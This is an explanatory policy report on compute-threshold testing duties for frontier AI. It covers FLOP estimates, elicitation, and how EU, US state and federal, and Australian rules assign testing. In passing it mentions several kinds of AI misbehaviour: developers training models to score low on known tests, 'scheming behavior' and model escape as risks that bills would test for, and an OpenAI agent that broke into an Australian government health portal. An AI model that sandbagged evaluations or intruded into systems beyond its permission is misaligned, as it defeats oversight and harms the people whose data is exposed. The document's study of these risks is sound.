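# Mandatory dangerous-capability testing triggered by compute thresholds, and its burden

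## What a compute-triggered testing duty is

A compute-triggered testing duty is a legal obligation to test an AI model for dangerous abilities once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. These abilities include helping an amateur make a biological weapon and carrying out a serious cyberattack. The amount of computation determines which models must be tested. Any restrictions that follow depend on the test result, so the developer of a huge model that turns out to be harmless has few obligations beyond the test.

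Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from an AI newsletter, describes the scheme in almost these terms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a longer academic defence and compare the scheme with filters in other fields. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform must assess the risks it creates for society once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. American environmental regulators begin a full ecological assessment only if an initial check shows that a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

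Heim and Koessler allow one exception to the rule that restrictions wait for test results. A regulator may require a few protections, such as guarding the model's files against theft, based on the amount of computation alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they later prove unnecessary. These are precautionary safeguards, which apply because nobody has ruled out a dangerous capability, even if nobody has found one.

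### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them little by little as the computer works through text cut into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. A common rule of thumb for language models is

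training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. This model would exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26.

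The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

There is no standard way to count compute yet. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large run that produces the basic model. The EU's AI Act also counts later steps such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the choice seldom mattered, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and never more than about 14%, except for one small robotics model. It matters more if developers move computation out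 of pre-training, a shift that Transformer identified in OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

### Tests, elicitation and capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues distinguish two main methods in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. In benchmarking, evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its performance. In red-teaming, they look for weaknesses more freely, for instance by trying to get round the model's refusals.

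Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser or fifty attempts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of 5 to 20 times more training compute. Evaluators who skip elicitation therefore underestimate what users will eventually be able to do with the model.

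Elicitation therefore directly affects a test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a capability the model has. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test reports a capability the model lacks. A negative result means only that the evaluators did not find the capability, and the model may still have it. Pistillo and colleagues note that it is far easier to show that a capability exists than to prove its absence.

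Turning test results into decisions requires a threshold set in advance. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which safeguards or restrictions become due, such as the level at which a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide much, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

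### The five parts of a duty

A complete duty might require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to have an outside body test it for biological and cyber capabilities before release, and to withhold it if it reaches a stated level in either. This invented example specifies who is covered, what event triggers a test, which risks the test addresses, who does the testing and what follows from the result. Two laws with the same compute threshold can differ on every other point.

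A covered developer is a company to which a given law or bill applies. The law can set conditions besides compute. The final version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Drafters also have to decide what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. SB 1047 treated the fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That is nearly as much computation as the example above used for its entire training, so ordinary fine-tuning would have fallen well below the threshold.

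The triggering event can be the start of training, its end, the release or a later change to the model. Some duties make sense before there is anything to test. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to have the means for a full shutdown before training began, according to the bill's summary. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model. Updates are harder to handle because developers alter models constantly. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating the tests periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, rather than for every version.

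Transformer lists the risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks and, more speculatively, models that copy themselves. Each added risk requires another set of tests, often with different specialists. Pistillo and colleagues single out biological weapons as hard to evaluate because the work requires domain expertise and involves information sensitive for national security.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, a government body or an independent evaluator. An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessment. Outsiders need much deeper access to the model than an ordinary customer has, and Pistillo and colleagues report that developers have been reluctant to grant it.

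The test result determines what the developer must do next. If the model reaches the capability threshold, the developer must apply safeguards or limit release. If it clearly falls short, the developer can go ahead and perhaps lift the precautionary safeguards. The drafters must also choose a default for cases in which the evaluators cannot tell. Inconclusive testing burdens the developer if the default is precaution and benefits it if the default is release.

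### Duties that resemble it

Four other legal duties often pass under the same name, and a law can contain several of them at once.

A duty to report compute requires a company to tell the government that it has trained, or plans to train, a model above the threshold. The company can comply without running any tests. A duty to publish whatever tests the developer has done goes further, but the developer still decides how much to test, and one that ran no tests can comply by saying so. Heim and Koessler point out, however, that even a bare obligation to share test results pushes companies to test, since an empty report looks irresponsible.

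An audit of a company's safety framework instead checks whether the company has followed its own document setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The auditor need not test the model itself. If the company has committed only to weak tests, it passes by running them. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, the California bill would have combined annual audits with detailed risk assessments by the developer.

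If releasing a model requires a licence, the developer must wait for an authority to consent, so a slow or undecided authority blocks the release. Under a plain testing duty, the developer may proceed once it has done the tests and complied with whatever the law requires as a result. Pistillo and colleagues describe a proposal that combined the two, a 2024 framework from four US senators that used a compute threshold for notification, evaluation and licensing.

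### Why compute comes first

A compute threshold avoids a practical problem with selecting models by capability. A law that did so would require a test of every model to learn which ones needed testing. Transformer argues that this would mean thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no danger, at a cost that many start-ups could not survive. A cheap screening test to decide which models get the full evaluation would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to run it on each finished model. The number of users is another possible trigger, but it is unknown until after release.

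Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because they have to plan the model's size and the amount of data in advance to reserve the chips. Compute also has some connection with capability, which regulators care about. Researchers have repeatedly found that general-purpose models make smaller prediction errors as training compute grows, and lower error tends to bring greater capability.

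Compute also tracks how much a developer can spend. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments and assume what they call a rather optimistic rental price. A company that can pay $70 million can probably pay for tests, and a university group will rarely come near that sum. This link weakens as computation gets cheaper. By their figures, the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and at that pace the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years. SB 1047's separate cost condition would have kept such cheaper runs out of scope.

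Outsiders can also check compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and a regulator could compare those records with a developer's declaration without seeing the model's design or training data. Evaluations are harder to check, since two competent teams can choose different methods and reach different answers. A compute threshold is also harder to evade than an evaluation, because cutting training compute generally produces a worse model, while a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to score low on them. But Pistillo and colleagues warn of creative accounting, such as combining several models that each stay under the threshold.

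The two fullest statements of this case are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and therefore argue that it should trigger only light, provisional requirements. They think regulators should base burdensome, final requirements on better measures, such as tested capability.

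### Origins, and the difficulty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in American policy. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) had to report their plans, security measures and the results of any red-teaming, but the order did not require them to test. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, questioning whether computation and cost should decide which models the state regulates.

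Choosing a threshold means trading the number of harmless models tested against the risk of missing a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler (2024) described a threshold of 10^26, above nearly every model that then existed, as likely to catch few harmless models but one that might miss a dangerous model. A threshold of 10^24 would leave a wide margin of safety but catch many models that later prove harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 models a year pass the lower threshold and one of them has the dangerous capability. The base rate, the share of tested models that have the capability, is then 1 in 30, and even a flawless test finds nothing in the other 29. If only five models pass the higher threshold and the dangerous one is not among them, all five tests come back negative and the dangerous model goes untested.

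A compute threshold low enough to catch dangerous models early will therefore produce mostly negative test results. Each test carries a burden, which includes the money, staff, computation and delay it requires and any risks it creates. Heim and Koessler's principle of proportion is easily met when crossing the threshold triggers only a notification letter. When it triggers months of specialist work on a model that turns out to be harmless, the principle is met only if the test's burden is small relative to what it reveals, and either the developer or the public has to pay for the work.

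## What current laws and bills require

Very few laws require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and none of those compared here specifies which test to use. At the start of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act was the only one in force that required developers to evaluate the models they trained with the most compute, and it lets them choose most of the methods. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar models, but these mainly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents. The bill that comes closest to requiring government testing has not passed Congress.

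The table separates a duty to test from a duty to disclose whatever tests the company chose to run, or to have those tests audited.

| Instrument | Trigger | Company-size condition | Capability test required | Tester | Consequence | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Yes, method left open | Developer; the Commission may run its own | Duty to reduce risks; fines | In force; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
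| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | None; large developers publish and follow their own plan | Developer, or an outsider it picks | Penalties for breaking its own plan | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | None specified | Similar to SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | None specified; annual audit | Similar to SB 53, plus auditor | Disclosure and incident reports | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
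| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 FLOP | None | Yes, designed by the government | US Department of Energy | No release without taking part; daily fines | Senate bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Tiers by revenue and AI spending | None named; regulator sets minimum rules for company plans | Developer; licensed verifier reviews the largest | Fines; emergency suspension | House bill, not passed |
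| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Yes, for serious risks | Developer; registered outsiders review | A judge may halt the model | Private draft |
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a secret cyber benchmark | None | Only for volunteers | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days' early government access | In effect; details secret |
| Australia's plan | Not yet set | Not yet set | Developer must allow one | AI Safety Institute | Penalties | Announced 10 November; no draft law |

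Conditions on a company's revenue or spending can matter as much as the compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $300 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI evenly over three years, or about $670 million a year. In Europe it must evaluate the model. In California it must publish only a basic report, because its revenue is too low for the heavier duties. Under the Senate bill, its model would go to the Department of Energy for testing. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier and require a yearly audit. Anthropic's proposal would not cover it, because its yearly spending is too low.

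### The European Union

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. A developer can contest this by showing that its model lacks such capabilities, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold.

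Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which is similar to the red-teaming described in the previous section, and must assess and reduce the risks. Admitting that it ran no tests would not be enough for a developer to comply, as it could be if the law required only disclosure. The Act does not list specific tests or set a capability threshold. Because the standard is the "state of the art", the duty can keep up with better methods without new legislation, but a company and the Commission can disagree about whether a given set of tests meets it.

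A voluntary Code of Practice supplies more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must evaluate their models for these risks and report to the Commission's AI Office before release. The chapter also calls for independent evaluators, with an exemption for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. But each signatory decides what level of risk is unacceptable, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same result.

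Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses to sign still has the duty in Article 55 and must find another way to show that it complies.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Its power to run evaluations is mostly a fallback for when a company's own information proves insufficient, under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use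 Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A unit that size can check some of the developers' work but could hardly repeat all of it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives the 29th. One set covered safety and security, including what companies do about independent external evaluations of their models. The Commission did not name the recipients. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. How much testing Article 55 requires in practice will depend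 on what the Commission accepts in cases like these.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires much less than SB 1047, a vetoed bill from the same state senator. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and any role outsiders played in them. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each new model, but it need not include risk assessments.

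SB 53 compels testing only indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks while letting them decide how much testing to promise. If a large developer's framework says that biologists will spend a month trying to get dangerous help from each new model, the developer breaks the law by releasing a model without doing this. A rival whose framework promises only a short in-house questionnaire complies by running the questionnaire. Either company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

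The law's defenders see this as a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators who act before there is good evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for it may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by having companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

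That reasoning supports using disclosure to learn which tests are worth requiring. Disclosure gives less reassurance about any one model in the meantime, since a government can check only the claims a company has made. Ziosi accepts that California will need more capacity to evaluate models and that SB 53 should not be the final step.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds annual audits from 2028, but these check only whether each company follows its own framework. To guarantee a minimum standard of testing, a state would have to write that standard itself or let the auditor judge whether the tests were good enough.

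### A compulsory test in the Senate

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much more direct approach in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which has long done classified work on nuclear weapons. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days from enactment to start standardised evaluations, some classified. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights (its trained parameters).

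The programme would test for signs of dangers including loss of control, use of the model as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a model pursues hidden aims. It would also cover harm to civil liberties and economic competition, which dangerous-capability evaluations don't usually include. The bill leaves the design of the tests to the department.

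Under the bill, a developer could not release its model without taking part in the tests and supplying what the department requests, and one that did so anyway would face daily fines. The model would not have to achieve a particular score. The department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, so the tests are partly intended to help work out what later rules should contain. Although this is the strongest American proposal on testing, it lacks the last part of the duty described in the previous section, a rule on what a developer must do after a given result.

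### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, resembles California's law but adds stronger supervision. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model.

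The middle tier covers companies that, over the preceding 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. The top tier's thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that reaches both must also retain an independent verification organisation, a body outside the AI industry that holds a licence from the Department of Commerce.

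The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a material and foreseeable chance that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer identifies its own thresholds and describes its own method, and the bill names no specific test. The report on each new model must list the assessments the developer made under its framework, but a developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so its list may be empty.

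The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and could use them to require particular kinds of evaluation. Whether the Act required testing would then depend largely on those regulations, which a later official could strengthen or weaken.

The licensed verifiers might also raise the standard of testing. Unlike an auditor, a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The bill's criterion is that the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with weak tests might therefore pass its yearly audit and still receive a critical report from its verifier. To get a licence, a verifier must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and it can lose the licence if they become obsolete.

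Verifiers must report at least every six months, but developers do not have to wait for a report before releasing a model. If a verifier reports in January and the developer releases a new model in March, the next report might not arrive until July.

The government could step in sooner in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost the company up to $10 million per violation per day. These orders are much stronger than anything in California's law, but someone must first find the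 danger, and the bill does not prescribe how to look for it.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In that form, the bill would therefore replace much of the existing American law on the subject as well as add to it.

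The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Representative Lori Trahan began to rework it. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

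### Anthropic's proposal and two narrower bills

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026 and shared a draft bill with members of Congress in October. The framework combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a financial condition of either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. It lists four areas of risk. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft.

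The draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, a requirement the FRONTIER Act does not state outright. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review both the companies and their models. The draft's enforcement powers are weaker, however. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable danger in the near future on the scale that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic, and only if that danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first.

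Anthropic has an interest in what its proposal says, since the rules would apply to it and would override some state laws. But a company seeking the lightest possible regulation would probably not have proposed a threshold ten times lower than the House bill's, though the conditions on revenue and spending exempt smaller competitors.

Two other bills each contain only part of a mandatory testing duty triggered by compute. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that use more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop a system and earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. It uses compute to decide who is covered, but its central duty is to keep the means to slow or shut down a system. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require federal evaluators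 to test whether a model can carry out AI research by itself before release. However, companies could decline to take part in the evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

### The voluntary federal scheme

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by their cyber abilities rather than by a compute threshold. A developer offers its model to the government, and federal agencies measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts set this period at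 90 days.

Every step requires the developer's consent. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval before release. The agencies test only the models that companies bring to them, so they can select by capability without testing every model. However, a company can withhold a dangerous model, and the order gives the agencies no power to object.

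The agencies had 60 days to design the scheme. On 3 August the White House announced that they had finished by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It also withheld the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) came out.

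Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a cyber benchmark would help developers train for it and show attackers what to attempt. But the government has kept the threshold for designation secret as well as the test questions, so the public can learn little when a model escapes designation. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

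### Australia's plan

Australia may go further than any of these. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, broke into a government portal for health statistics, and OpenAI did not alert the Australian government until September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards in response, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

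Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their frontier models, manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to the ministers' joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. Developers would have to open their models to testers they had not chosen, whereas in Europe the developer does most of the testing. The Australian approach would place much of the work on a public body, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to do it.

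The plan has no legal force yet. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has not published a draft law or a starting date, or set a threshold for which companies and models to cover. For now the government describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, so a developer could not tell whether its next model would need a test.

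## How well compute selects the models worth testing

A compute threshold determines which models must undergo a dangerous-capability evaluation. It can catch a harmless model, whose developer then pays for tests that find nothing, or miss a dangerous one, which then reaches the public untested.

If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, the evaluation can correct the error, because restrictions depend on its result. But nothing later in the scheme catches a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so a regulator would need a better measure than compute to reduce both.

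The case for compute thresholds assumes that capability rises with training compute, that new dangers therefore appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before training it. If all of this is true, a law that requires testing for only the largest models will find each new danger about as soon as it exists. To catch dangers when they first appear, Transformer proposes setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up. It does not address what should happen later, when smaller models acquire the same abilities.

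### Capability and training compute

Capability rises with compute on average, but less regularly for any particular ability. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since steady progress looks sudden if an answer earns credit only when every digit is right. But regulators often care about whether an answer is entirely right, because nearly correct instructions for making a weapon may not work. They therefore can't use the smooth decline in prediction errors to determine how much compute makes a model dangerous. Hooker objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

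Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B. Better data and training methods explain much of this. However, these examples compare parameter counts, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as one with 80 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. None of the four models appears on a list of models above 10^25 FLOP kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The examples show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but they don't show a model below a legal threshold beating one above it.

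*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and o3-mini probably took less. If so, a rule based only on a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have required tests of o1 but not of o3-mini, even though o3-mini was as good at coding.

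Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic improvements halve the training compute required about every nine months. A tenfold saving takes 3.3 halvings, so at this rate an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in two and a half years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would by then miss many new models with that ability.

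Computation after training further weakens the link between training compute and ability. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better with more computation at this stage, called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once may take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from extra inference can reach a plateau, which researchers need substantial time to get past. Giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more inference might waste most of it.

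None of the laws that *Beyond Training* compares attaches a duty to inference compute, and such a law would be hard to write. A model's training compute is the same whoever uses it, but its inference compute depends on how much each user is willing to spend, so the same model could exceed an inference threshold when a government laboratory uses it and fall below it when a student does.

### Where new dangers appear first

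The most capable model is no longer always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so on these estimates a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both models, while a threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered both. A threshold set well below the largest training runs can still cover a more capable model that used less compute, but it triggers more tests.

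In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Any danger would have appeared in the teacher first, so testing the teacher would have given warning. But if the duty to test begins only at release and the developer keeps the teacher in-house, nobody has to test either model.

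Even when testing catches a dangerous ability, the warning may be short. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the most capable models by about four months. If that lag applies to a dangerous ability found in a leading closed model, the public has about four months to prepare before an open-weight model has it too. The lag is an average over general ability, so a particular skill could spread faster or slower.

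Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, 2025) expect small and large models to become even closer in capability. Their mathematical model implies that each increase in compute adds less capability than the last, so even companies whose spending grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage. This result assumes that models keep learning to predict text from the same kind of data, but developers now also train them in other ways. If the result holds, testing the largest models will give less and less warning of what other models will be able to do.

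### What anyone knows before training

Developers plan pre-training compute in advance, but later stages may be harder to predict because developers can extend them when a model is improving quickly. Post-training once took about 1% of the total, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report 2025 industry estimates of 10 to 20%. A developer that expects to finish just below the threshold may therefore cross it late in the project, with little time to arrange tests.

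Outsiders know much less about a model's compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes are below that level but can't rule out. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In a check against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be below the threshold. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small difference in how compute is counted would determine whether the law covered them.

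Epoch infers some of its compute figures from capability, so those entries can't be evidence that compute predicts capability. A regulator that can demand records from a developer or cloud provider would avoid this circularity.

### Hooker's alternative and the replies

Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also argues that governments have not said which future dangers the thresholds are meant to catch, which makes it hard to judge whether they work. Models already cause harm at far lower levels of compute, for instance by producing toxic text or revealing private details from their training data. She recommends adjusting the threshold automatically each year to cover a fixed percentile of newly released models, and replacing compute as the sole criterion with an index of several measures.

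Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose, which is to identify which models need closer scrutiny. They expect algorithms to improve gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust, and think other laws can address some risks from smaller models. Transformer adds that a law could count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or could also cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold.

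Treating compute as only a first filter largely answers the complaint about harmless models, since the evaluation will usually clear them. Dangerous models below the threshold remain a problem because they are never evaluated. Catching them depends on regulators lowering the threshold in time, which the law may not allow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the regulator to review the threshold every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would only allow the regulator to raise it.

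Hooker's percentile has a weakness too, because it depends on how many models are counted. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5% contains 10 models. If they also release 200 small variants, the top 5% contains 20, although nothing at the frontier has changed. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a separate model before it could calculate the threshold.

### How many models a fixed threshold catches

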